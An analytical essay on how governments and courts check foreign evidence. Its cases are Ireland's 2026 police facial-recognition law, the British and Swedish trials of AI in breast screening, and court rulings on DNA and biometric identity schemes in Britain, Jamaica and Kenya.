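The police had wanted face recognition for years. Their modernisation plan for 2016–2021 mentioned it, and their 2019 digital strategy made it a priority. But in December 2020 Ireland told researchers it had no plans to introduce the technology in the next year or two, and in December 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended against using it in CCTV devices. McEntee cited the foreign forces five months later. This fits Steiner-Khamsi's finding that governments cite foreign examples during domestic disputes to support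 reforms already proposed at home, though one speech is weak evidence of a motive.

### Critics ask for Irish evidence

The government first planned to add facial recognition to a bill on police recording devices that was already before parliament. In February 2023 Simon Harris, then justice minister, said police would use it only retrospectively, with judicial oversight and strict prior approval.

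On 10 May 2023, in *Policing Facial Recognition Technologies*, seven academics and campaigners replied to the argument that police in other countries used facial recognition (Farries, Cronin and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledged that some EU states used it, but wrote that "this fact alone is not reason for Ireland to follow the example". They asked for "Ireland-specific data" to show that the technology was necessary, a comparison with less intrusive methods, and minimum accuracy levels set in advance by the government. They also wanted to know the demographic make-up of the places where police would use it. With this information, officials could have made the forecast that Rose's lesson-drawing requires.

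Farries and colleagues used foreign examples too. They pointed out that other jurisdictions, including Boston and some other American cities, had begun to ban police use of facial recognition, and that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had backed away from selling the technology to police. By their own standard, a ban elsewhere is not a sufficient reason for Ireland to have one, but the bans did show that McEntee's list was incomplete. They also mentioned a Dutch court that had stopped an AI system, but that system was used to detect fraud, not to recognise faces.

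The plan to amend the existing bill failed for political reasons. In April 2023, the chair of parliament's justice committee raised concerns and the Green Party declined to support the plan. In June, the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, said facial recognition would get its own bill, which gave parliament a chance to examine the evidence.

### The police case in parliament

The government published a draft in December 2023. It would have let the Garda Síochána, Ireland's national police, look for suspects in listed serious offences among images it already held, if a chief superintendent approved in writing. On 13 February 2024 the committee questioned the police, the data protection regulator, lawyers, campaigners and a rape crisis organisation.

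Drew Harris, the police commissioner, argued that officers could not get through modern evidence by hand. He had told the committee in November that an investigation could involve thousands of hours of CCTV, and that software would find all of a person's appearances months faster. Some written submissions added that the technology was important for tackling crime across borders.

The argument about hours depends on how long Irish officers spend watching footage, so it does not need a foreign precedent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, offered a way to test it in a guideline that advises police to consider whether officers could do the matching by hand in a reasonable time. In one of the guideline's worked scenarios, in which police search CCTV footage for suspects in a serious crime, the Board concluded that facial recognition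 could be lawful. Irish police could have answered the Board's question with figures from a few closed investigations, which would also have given the campaigners some of the Irish data they wanted.

As evidence of accuracy, the police presented February 2023 test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which an algorithm called cloudwalk_mt_007 scored over 99%. This was much better evidence than a list of users, because the police named a laboratory, a date and an algorithm. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who had signed the 2023 note, objected that the algorithm's workings were secret. She also argued that debating accuracy obscured a bigger issue, since the technology threatened fundamental rights whether or not it was accurate.

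### Why 99% was a poor guide to CCTV

In June 2024 the AI Advisory Council, a group of experts the government had set up that January, gave three reasons to be wary of such scores. The first was that test images are often better than those from real cases, where a suspect on CCTV may be far away, badly lit or looking down.

The second reason was that the NIST results came from comparing similar images, such as two police mugshots. Comparing a mugshot with a frame of CCTV footage is harder, because the two images differ in angle, light and sharpness even when they show the same person. The police also did not plan to perform the task that produced the 99% figure. Harris told the committee, "It is not our intention to run images against a database." Officers would start with a face in one recording and look for it in others, so there might be no clear photograph on either side of the comparison.

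The Council's third reason was that an average can hide large differences between groups. In a hypothetical test, an algorithm recognises people in 99.8% of the images of one group, which make up 90% of the test set, and in 94% of the images of a second group, which make up the other 10%. Its overall score is 99.2%, but its error rate is thirty times as high for the second group as for the first (6% against 0.2%).

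Less accurate software could still save officers time. If it scanned 200,000 faces in the footage of a riot and wrongly reported 0.5% of them as the suspect, officers would have 1,000 false sightings to reject. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take under six hours, far less than watching all the footage. The greater danger is that a tired officer accepts one of the false sightings.

The Council advised the government not to buy or deploy facial recognition until independent evaluators had tested it in real conditions relevant to Irish policing. It wanted an independent group of Irish experts to judge whether NIST's tests and other foreign studies met that standard. But it went too far in stating that no independent study had evaluated the technology in real-world conditions. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had sent volunteers past cameras at real police deployments in 2022.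 That part of the study concerned live use, though. For its retrospective tests, as McLaughlin points out, staff took most of the photographs themselves and generally retook any that were out of focus or showed the person's eyes shut.

Birhane was both a Council member and one of the campaigners, so the Council's advice was not wholly independent of the campaign. That is a reason to examine its arguments rather than count it as another opponent of the technology. Its argument about mismatched images holds up regardless of who makes it, because anyone can check what NIST compared.

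### The parliamentary library checks the evidence

The library's July 2025 briefing was the broadest official check on the case. In it, McLaughlin compared legal rules, kinds of police use and research on accuracy, mostly from Britain and the EU, but not how many crimes police in different countries had solved with the technology.

Her legal comparison was the most useful part. After describing the British court ruling that South Wales Police had failed to check their software for bias, she identified the equivalent Irish law, a 2014 act that requires public bodies to have regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. She concluded that Irish police might have to satisfy themselves that their own software had no unacceptable bias. This is a good way to use a foreign case, because she found the domestic rule that would make the lesson apply.

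The briefing had weaker evidence on McEntee's original claim about who used the technology. It relied on a 2019 study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights for Europe as a whole, which found few examples of live use, mostly tests in the UK, Germany, France, Hungary and Sweden. It also cited a survey of criminal investigations from 2020, published in 2021, which found that retrospective use was most common. For a member of parliament reading the briefing in 2025, this evidence was four to six years old. The evidence on Britain was more recent, with accuracy research from 2023 and a regulator's report covering 2023–24.

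The evidence that the technology reduces crime was also weak. McLaughlin cited a University of Virginia undergraduate thesis that compared crime in American cities before and after they banned facial recognition. It found little evidence that the technology deterred crime and concluded that police had no basis for believing it improved public safety. That conclusion goes too far, because the technology might help detectives identify offenders without deterring anyone, and the Irish police wanted it for identifying offenders. The briefing's Irish evidence on whether cameras prevent crime was a 2012 study of ordinary CCTV, which found that some kinds of crime fell in areas with cameras and others rose.

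The briefing appeared 17 months after the hearings, too late to help the committee question witnesses, but it gave members a summary of the objections before the government published its final bill.

### Two very different police databases

The UK's Police National Database has over 16.5 million facial records, so a British officer who searches for an unknown face may get a list of possible names. Harris told the committee in November 2023 that his force had "no database of pictures" to run images against. An Irish officer would get more footage of the same person and then have to identify them by ordinary police work.

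Because the Irish plan has no database, British results are a poor guide to Irish ones, even if both forces buy the same software. The plan is also less intrusive in one respect, because it would not search the photographs of millions of people whom police have arrested in the past. It would still analyse the faces of everyone who walked past a camera near a crime.

Ireland will have to build a database, however. Prüm II, an EU regulation on police cooperation in force since 2024, requires member states to keep national databases of the facial images of suspects and convicted people, and to let other members search them automatically. Ireland could have stayed out, but in April 2022, a month before McEntee's speech, the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) voted to opt in. She could therefore have cited a coming legal commitment to Ireland's partners, which would have been a stronger argument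 than the fact that they used the technology. But the commitment covers only exchanging and searching stored images, not analysing CCTV footage with AI.

### Ireland's partial exemption from the AI Act

Irish participants on both sides often assumed that the EU's AI Act would protect people from misuse. The committee wanted the bill to comply with EU law, and the Advisory Council advised the government to build in compliance with the Act. But under Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, Ireland can choose whether to take part in many EU laws on policing and criminal justice.

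According to Recital 40, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, this position exempts Ireland from some of the Act's policing rules. These include the ban on live facial recognition by police, the conditions attached to the ban's exceptions, and the rule that police must ask a judge or an administrative authority to approve certain retrospective searches. Ireland is still bound by the other rules, such as the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV. The exemption also applies only to kinds of police or judicial cooperation in which Ireland is not bound by the related EU rules. Since Ireland opted in to Prüm II, it probably cannot rely on the exemption when it exchanges images under that regulation.

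The government did not accept even this much. In February 2025 Jim O'Callaghan, the new justice minister, told the Dáil that Protocol 21 "does not arise", because it applies only to laws based on the part of the EU treaty that covers policing and justice, and the AI Act has a different legal basis. That explains why Ireland's general right to stay out does not apply, but recital 40 relies on a separate provision, Article 6a of the protocol, which deals specifically with data protection rules in policing. McLaughlin presented both the recital and the minister's answer without deciding between them. She also noted that Ireland wrote a 2016 EU directive on police data into its own law even though the directive contains a similar passage.

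So nobody can safely cite the AI Act as proof that a judge will check Irish police searches. If the exemption applies, that protection has to come from Irish law.

### The 2025 Bill and a new term

The government published its bill on 11 December 2025, with a Dáil debate due a week later. The Department of Justice said the technology would save "thousands of hours", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Government backs bill on biometric technology* (2025). This was the police's domestic argument, and it was stronger than the minister's original appeal to foreign forces.

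The draft had allowed "biometric identification", but the bill allowed "biometric analysis" instead. The new term allows police to use software to find and sort appearances of a face or other physical feature in material from an investigation, whether or not they know who the person is. They may not use it to compare the face with a database of named people. If a camera records a man setting fire to a car, the software could find him in footage from nearby streets but could not search police photographs to identify him.

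The library had only a few days to analyse the bill. In *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a December digest with the same title as the July briefing, McLaughlin (2025) warned that the AI Act does not define "biometric analysis". This left it unclear whether the software would count as high-risk, a category that brings duties such as human oversight and annual reports. Róisín Á Costello, a barrister and law lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, and Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticised the bill in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*.

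Later a minister told the upper house, the Seanad, that the bill distinguished analysis from identification "irrespective of what the AI Act says", as quoted in The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a critical commentary on the law. This is hard to reconcile with O'Callaghan's answer of February 2025. If Ireland is fully bound by the AI Act, a new word in an Irish statute cannot exempt a system that meets the EU's definition. The government would have more freedom if Ireland were partly exempt, but it had told parliament that the exemption did not arise.

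### The late amendment for foreign police

The text the Dáil passed on 13 May 2026 allowed biometric analysis for arrestable offences (those punishable by five years in prison or more), state security and missing people. In the Seanad, the government added a fourth purpose, cooperation with police forces and similar authorities abroad. For this purpose, the crime need not be an arrestable offence. Irish police may therefore use the software for a foreign force in a case too minor for them to use it in their own investigations.

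The Gist argues that this makes Ireland a loophole for the whole EU. A foreign force that needs a judge's approval to search footage could send it to Ireland, where officers could run the analysis without that approval. The wording could allow this, but officers may use only data from documents that the Garda Síochána obtained "in the course of the relevant investigation". A court might decide that this excludes footage sent by a foreign force for its own investigation. The foreign force would still have to follow its own law when it used the results.

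In 2022 the minister cited foreign police forces as a reason for Ireland to have the technology. By 2026 the amendment had also made helping those forces one of the technology's legal purposes.

### What parliament's checks changed

In February 2024 the Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the General Scheme of the Garda Síochána* (2024) had made 32 recommendations. Some, such as publishing the reasons for introducing the technology, concern what the government should do rather than what the law should say. The table compares 13 of the others with the final law, the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026). (The Oireachtas is the Irish parliament.)

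| Number | What the committee recommended | What the 2026 Act does | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Make clear whether police may search a database | Gives no power to search a database of named people | Yes |
| 16 | Bring the definition of biometric data into line with EU law | Uses a similar definition, minus fingerprints and DNA-type samples | Largely |
| 29 | Add more serious offences to the list | Replaces the list with all arrestable offences | Largely |
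| 31 | Review the code of practice regularly | Requires a review at least every five years | Yes |
| 5 | Have a judge review all use against criteria set in law | Has a judge report at least yearly, but sets no such criteria | Partly |
| 26 | Publish yearly statistics, including false matches | Requires a written list of uses, but not publication | Partly |
| 32 | Consult on the code, including with the groups most affected | Requires consultation with five official bodies and publication of the draft | Partly |
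| 20 | Allow use only where "strictly necessary" | Requires use to be "necessary and proportionate", and presumes that it is if police follow the rules | No |
| 21 | Require approval from a judge or independent authority | Requires no prior approval | No |
| 24 | Set a fixed delay between recording and analysis | Bars analysis "in real time" and leaves time limits to the code | No |
| 9 | Require a yearly independent audit, with results by race and gender | Has no such requirement | No |
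| 11 | Provide for immediate withdrawal of technology that performs badly | Has no such provision | No |
| 13 | Tell the defence before trial that police used the technology | Has no such requirement | No |

The clearest success was over databases. The committee noticed that the draft allowed comparisons the police commissioner said he did not want, and the final law leaves them out. The government gave up little, though, because the police were not asking for that power.

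The Act has weaker approval rules than the draft that the committee criticised. The draft required a chief superintendent to approve each use, and the committee wanted a judge to do so instead. The Act requires approval from neither. The yearly report by a judge was already in the draft, so it did not result from the committee's criticism. The Act requires an officer to review the results and judge them reliable enough before police use them. But that officer can belong to the investigating team, whereas the committee wanted trained officers from outside the investigation to do the processing.

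The 99% figure had no clear effect on the law. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require the independent test in Irish conditions that the Advisory Council wanted before any purchase. The government could still commission that test before it buys software. It could also write accuracy requirements into the code of practice, which both houses of parliament must approve.

The Act became law on 16 July 2026, but its powers take effect only on dates the justice minister sets by order. It is less clear whether the code must also be in place first. Ireland's human rights commission raised this question about the draft in May 2024. The Act says police must follow "any applicable code of practice", which could mean that they may start without one.

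In December 2025 the government approved work on a second bill, for retrospective and live identification, which would let police compare faces with a database of named people. In its announcement, gov.ie's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures Government approval to publish legislation to enable Gardaí*, the government promised that live use would comply with Article 5 of the AI Act, which contains the ban and its exceptions. The bill would bring Irish police much closer to doing what British police do, so British evidence would be more relevant than it was in 2022. The committee's unanswered questions about where the photographs would come from and who would be added to the database would also matter much more.

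## How is foreign evidence checked when the AI is medical?

British health officials wanted AI that reads breast X-rays to be tested in local conditions before they bought it. A British trial of 660,000 women began recruiting in November 2026, although a large Swedish trial had already produced good results. Irish law does not require police to run this kind of test before they buy facial recognition.

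Breast screening programmes regularly X-ray women who have no symptoms, because cancer is easier to treat when found early. In Sweden and Britain, two specialists normally read each X-ray, or mammogram, and the programme recalls the woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Screening misses some cancers, and those that appear before the next screening are called interval cancers. Screening also does harm. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, and some of the cancers it finds would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), so women have treatment they did not need. An AI system that finds more cancers is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

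### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers on the Swedish MASAI trial randomly divided 105,934 women at four sites into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January.

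| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interim results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

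The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and narrowly succeeded. A health minister could fairly say that AI-supported reading was about as safe as the usual method by this measure. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published, described the 12% as a reduction and did not mention that it could be due to chance.

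The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Because women were assigned to groups at random, about the same number in each should have had cancer, so most of the 76 would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, and others may be overdiagnosis. An expert panel favored the first explanation in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, since cancers caught early should not appear in them.

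### What has to match

The Swedish result is more likely to hold in Britain if the two screening programmes are alike in the ways that affect it.

| | Swedish trial | British screening |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of readers | Two | Two |
| Period in which interval cancers can appear | Two years of follow-up | Three years between screenings |
| Age | A quarter of the women were under 47 | 50 to 70 |
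| Ethnicity | Not recorded | British trial will compare groups |
| Scanners | One type | Several makes |
| AI | One product | Four companies' products in the British trial |

The workload saving depends mostly on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. Using one radiologist instead of two for every mammogram would halve the reading, so nearly all of Sweden's 44% saving must come from dropping second readings. A country that already uses one reader can't make that saving, though AI might still help it find more cancers. In a South Korean study of single reading, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled this study with MASAI and a third trial, but advised against using the pooled figure because the trials addressed different questions. Favourable results from different settings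 therefore can't be counted as repeated evidence for the same system.

The recall rate also affects whether AI does more good than harm. In an interim analysis of the Swedish trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they didn't. That difference of about two women per 1,000 would mean roughly 4,200 more recalls a year among the 2.1 million women Britain screens.

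Officials could use Pearl and Bareinboim's formula to reweight the Swedish results to British ages, but not to Britain's ethnic mix, because the researchers had not recorded participants' ethnicity. The radiologists in the trial were also moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might get different results.

Software also changes quickly. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 of a model gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version appears better, but because the score decides which women get a second reader under the Swedish rules, a hospital that installed it would be using a somewhat different system from the one in the trial.

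### Why Britain said no in 2021

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the National Health Service (NHS) on screening, has a published process for considering major changes. It commissioned a University of Warwick team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips to review AI. In September 2021 the team published *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues), which covered 12 studies from Sweden, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain.

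Five small laboratory studies found that AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. But in three larger studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of the 36 systems were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

Freeman and colleagues thought the studies were a poor guide to British screening, partly because none had tested AI while radiologists were using it in a real programme. In eight of the 12, researchers had chosen samples in which between 7.4% and 73.8% of the women had cancer, whereas screening finds it in less than 1%. Radiologists also behave differently in a laboratory, where nobody's treatment depends on their answer. Only one study had fixed in advance the score at which the AI would flag a mammogram, and choosing the score afterwards can make software look better than it is.

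No study in the review used British data, according to the longer version written for the committee, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022), *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*. This was partly because the review's own rules excluded some studies with British data, as a respondent from the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, pointed out. The respondent asked the reviewers to reconsider one of the rules.

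The UK National Screening Committee decided not to recommend AI. In *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), it explained what would change its mind, such as evidence that AI could replace scarce experts, or find more early cancers without causing unnecessary tests. It had also asked 58 people and organisations for comments, and it published the eight replies with its own answers in its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021). Hologic, which makes scanners, accepted that the lack of British data ruled out using AI immediately. But it argued that the shortage of radiologists also ruled out "business as usual", and it wanted the NHS to introduce AI gradually, starting with sorting mammograms by risk. The committee replied that each use of AI raised different problems, which researchers needed to study first.

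### The British trial

The government announced the British trial, EDITH, in February 2025. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would test five AI systems from April. But recruitment began in Cambridge 19 months later, with four companies taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. About 30 centres will join.

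The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes the design. Researchers randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods. On some days, two people read each mammogram as usual. On others, AI checks for cancers after one person has read the mammogram. On the remaining days, AI reads the mammogram first, as in Sweden, and its score determines whether one or two people read it. At least one person reads every mammogram, and women can opt out.

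The researchers randomly assign each centre one AI product to use. Near the end of the trial, they will test all the products on the same mammograms to find out which works best with each make of scanner. They will also compare results by age, ethnicity and income.

The British researchers used the Swedish results without assuming they would hold in Britain. They will consider AI a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a threshold they chose to match an early Swedish result (6.1 with AI against 5.1 without). They will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000, about the increase in Sweden's interim analysis, so AI would only just pass if Britain got exactly the Swedish results.

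Enrolment continues until November 2028, and the main analysis will follow in 2029. The final analysis, which includes interval cancers, needs more than three years of follow-up, so it can't come before late 2031. According to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

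### Germany's faster route and the cost of waiting

Germany moved faster. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists there used AI in the national programme while researchers studied the results. The reasons it gives for using AI are a shortage of radiologists and new guidelines that recommend screening younger and older women, which will mean more mammograms to read. Germany collected its own evidence rather than simply trusting Sweden's. This approach gives answers sooner, but unless women are randomly assigned to AI screening, a difference in results may come from the women or their doctors rather than the software.

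Supporters of AI can reasonably object that Britain's caution leads to avoidable deaths. If the Swedish gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women carried over in full, British screening would find about 2,900 more cancers a year. The present programme prevents about 1,300 deaths a year. In 2018–19 it found 8.4 cancers per 1,000 women in England. At that rate it would find about 17,600 a year across the UK, or roughly 14 for every death it prevents. If finding the extra cancers prevented deaths at the same rate, AI would prevent a little over 200 deaths a year. It would also spare radiologists more than 1.8 million of their 4.2 million readings a year.

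The estimate of 200 deaths is rough and may well be too high, because some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed and the fall in interval cancers was small and uncertain. But the estimate is large enough that the objection deserves an answer.

Adopting the wrong system can also cost lives. In one study from the 2021 review, AI labelled 53% of women as low risk, and that group had 10% of the cancers that radiologists had found. If the English programme had used that system in 2018–19 and nobody had read the low-risk mammograms, the programme could have missed about 1,500 of the 15,285 cancers it found. Rejecting AI in 2021 was therefore reasonable. The trial is also cheap, at about £11 million, or £17 per woman, and about 440,000 participants will get AI-assisted reading while it runs.

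The delay in starting is harder to defend. Sweden was already recruiting when Warwick published its review, and enrolled its 106,000 women in 20 months. Its first interim results came out in 2023, and Britain took more than three years after that to recruit anyone. EDITH started 19 months later than planned. On the estimate of 200 deaths a year, that delay could mean more than 300 deaths, and it produced no evidence. Some of the time was needed for preparation, such as ethical approval, which came in November 2025.

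### What medicine has that policing lacks

Researchers in several countries use the same outcomes to judge breast screening, namely cancers found, women recalled and interval cancers. Police forces mostly publish alerts and arrests, partly because the people their cameras miss are harder to count. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually and is recorded in a cancer registry, but nobody records a wanted person the cameras miss. The nearest substitute for such a record is a test that sends volunteers past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

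Medical researchers also register their trials and say in advance what would count as success. Anyone can read EDITH's limit on recalls now and check it against the results in 2029. Huawei's figure of a 46% fall in crime in Nairobi came with no such target, so there was no similar way to hold the company to account.

Finally, the National Screening Committee, which neither sells nor operates the software, reviews the evidence and can advise against using it. Ministers could overrule the committee, but they would have to do so against a published review. Police in England and Wales had no equivalent body when they began using live facial recognition. The planned regulator may fill part of this gap, but its announced tasks and the planned bias tests would not show whether the cameras help to solve crime.

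Police can fairly reply that medicine has an easier question to answer. A woman who attends screening takes the risk and may benefit herself, and in EDITH she can refuse AI. A passer-by cannot easily refuse a face scan, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A trial cannot settle whether that exchange is fair, but it could measure the size of the benefit, and police could borrow EDITH's method of randomising by day. A force with camera vans could list suitable places and dates, randomly choose which ones get a van, and compare arrests, wrongful stops and officers' hours with those on days when the same officers worked without one.

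## Who checks borrowed evidence, and what would a proper check ask?

Britain's National Screening Committee reviewed foreign studies of breast-screening AI because that is its job. Few countries assign anyone to do the same for surveillance or identity systems. Several bodies can still check the foreign examples ministers cite, but each examines only part of the evidence.

| Body | What it can demand | One success or failure |
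|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary research service | Usually nothing; it relies on published work and willing officials | Ireland's parliamentary library compared the legal rules well, but 17 months after the hearings |
| Ministry writing an impact assessment | Anything its own staff hold | Serbia's Interior Ministry cited countries that use cameras and left out places restricting them |
| Data protection authority | The assessment and supporting documents | Serbia's commissioner rejected that assessment, but the cameras stayed up |
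| Auditor | Contracts, payments and records | Zambia's auditor-general found the vendor still controlling key parts of a camera network, after the country had paid for it |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, once somebody sues | The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not checked their software for bias |

Researchers and impact assessors can review a proposal before the government decides, while auditors and courts usually get involved after it has spent the money. The ministry has the best access to information before the decision, but it also wants the system.

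Some governments tell officials to look abroad. Canada's Cabinet Directive on Regulation asks departments to consider aligning new regulations with those of other jurisdictions and to justify requirements that are peculiar to Canada. But officials don't have to show that the foreign rule achieved anything, and the directive doesn't apply when a police force buys cameras without making a regulation. EU data protection law lists what police must put in an impact assessment, including the risks and the measures to reduce them, but the list doesn't include foreign evidence. A ministry can therefore comply whether its foreign examples are good, bad or missing.

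### How a European court compared countries

The European Court of Human Rights' *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) concerned S., a child acquitted of attempted robbery, and Michael Marper, whose prosecution for harassment had ended without a trial. Police in England kept their fingerprints and DNA indefinitely, as the law then allowed for anyone arrested for a recordable offence.

The judges surveyed the law in other member states of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs. At least 20 states stored DNA information from criminal cases. Five of these had to destroy it automatically after an acquittal or a dropped case, and ten more did the same with narrow exceptions. After an acquittal, Finland could keep it for one year, Denmark for ten and France for 25. Only the United Kingdom expressly let police keep the DNA of acquitted people systematically and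 without a time limit. Even within the UK, Scotland kept unconvicted people's DNA only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, for three years, or five with a judge's consent.

The British government replied that it was ahead of other countries in using DNA, so comparing it with their less developed databases had little value. The judges disagreed. Other states had set limits despite knowing the advantages of a larger database, and this agreement reduced the freedom the court would normally leave to a national government. The judges added that any state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

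The court used a count of countries, which is usually weak evidence, to decide how strictly to examine Britain's reasons, and then examined them. The states had not reached their positions independently, since a 1981 convention and a 1992 recommendation from the Council of Europe had urged all of them to limit storage. That matters less to a court applying shared standards than to a minister who wants to know whether something works. The agreement was also rather loose, with limits ranging from immediate destruction to 25 years, so it supports having a limit but doesn't show what the limit should be.

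By September 2005, according to the government, the DNA database held 181,000 profiles that police would have had to destroy under the pre-2001 rules. Police had linked 8,251 of them to crime scenes, in cases involving 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The European Court of Human Rights called this evidence impressive but noted that it did not show how many links led to convictions, or how many convictions depended on keeping unconvicted people's samples. In ten of the government's 18 example cases, a suspect's DNA had matched a trace from an earlier crime. Police could have made those matches at the time of arrest without keeping the sample afterward.

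The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime. Britain still lost because they found its power to keep DNA "blanket and indiscriminate". Arrest totals for facial recognition raise the same question of how many arrests needed a system this broad.

Parliament replaced the British rules in 2012 with time limits close to Scotland's. Police destroyed innocent people's DNA records, according to the Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

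### Jamaica's judges and the Indian ruling

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the law behind Aadhaar, the national identity system. The majority let the government require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits, but struck down provisions that let private companies demand it. One judge, Dhananjaya Chandrachud, dissented and would have struck down the whole scheme. Judges in two other countries soon had to consider the ruling.

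Jamaica's 2017 identity law would have made every citizen and resident enrol in a national database, with a photograph and fingerprints, and made refusal without a reasonable excuse a crime. The law was not yet in force when Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament who supported a national identity system in principle, challenged it. Both sides cited the Indian ruling, and three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica struck the law down in *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019).

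The attorney general had also cited three American rulings, and the chief justice, Bryan Sykes, explained why none of them helped. In one, the US Supreme Court had upheld New York's records of patients who received certain dangerous drugs. New York collected no biometric data and destroyed the records after five years, and patients could stay out of them by declining the drug. American judges also don't require a government to choose the least intrusive method, but Jamaica's test does. An official could truthfully say that an American court had approved a government database, but that would prove nothing about Jamaica's.

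Sykes made a similar comparison with India. Besides biometrics, Aadhaar required only four facts about a person's life, and the majority of the Indian judges had treated enrolment as voluntary. India's government had also presented evidence, including a study which found that only 15 of every 100 rupees of aid reached the intended person. Jamaica's government relied on a single official's statement. She cited a survey of 1,050 people without explaining how the researchers had chosen them, and international rules against money laundering without giving evidence that banks were unable to identify their customers. Sykes remarked that she had not even compared Jamaica with similar countries to show that compulsion was necessary.

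Another judge, David Batts, called the Indian ruling "highly persuasive" though not binding. He noted that India's constitution has no express right to privacy and allows "fair just and reasonable" exceptions to rights. Jamaica's expressly protects privacy and requires limits to be "demonstrably justified". He then applied Jamaica's test and concluded that India's test would have given the same result.

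Both Sykes and Batts preferred Chandrachud's dissent to the majority's reasoning. *The Afterlife Of The Aadhaar Dissent* (2019), a commentary on the Indian legal news site LiveLaw, called the similarities between Jamaica's scheme and Aadhaar clear and described the Jamaican ruling as an example of a dissent gaining influence abroad. Relying on an opinion that lost in its own country can look like choosing convenient evidence.

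Doyle (2016), in *Constitutional Cases, Foreign Law and Theoretical Authority*, argues that a foreign judgment can give judges a reason to understand a legal idea in a particular way, but not a reason to decide a case in a particular way. He compares judges facing conflicting authorities to a reader with two expert translations of Aristotle that disagree. Consulting more translators will not help, so the reader has to study the translators' reasons. Doyle also warns that judges may select the foreign cases they like. The Jamaican judges did better. They set out the Indian majority's reasoning and found that Jamaica's law failed under it too, so their result did not depend on which Indian judge they preferred.

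The Supreme Court of Jamaica, however, would not have given a count of countries the weight it had in Strasbourg. Sykes rejected the idea that judges should leave governments more freedom where countries disagree. He attributed the idea to a consensus among European Union members, but the court that developed it belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation. In 2021 Jamaica passed a new identity law that made enrolment voluntary.

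### A witness from the Indian case in Kenya

Kenya created its identity scheme, known as Huduma Namba ("service number"), through an amendment that took effect in January 2019. That April, judges let enrolment begin, provided the government did not make it compulsory or require the number for public services, according to Mondaq's *Kenya's Huduma Namba Ambition Fraught With Risk*. The government said it collected biometric data from 36 million people in April and May, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*.

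The main judgment is the High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has trouble getting identity papers, complained that the government had not learned enough from identity systems abroad, and cited Aadhaar as a warning. It called Anand Venkatanarayanan, a cybersecurity expert who had given evidence against Aadhaar in India. He testified that Kenya's system had a similar design to Aadhaar and would therefore have similar problems.

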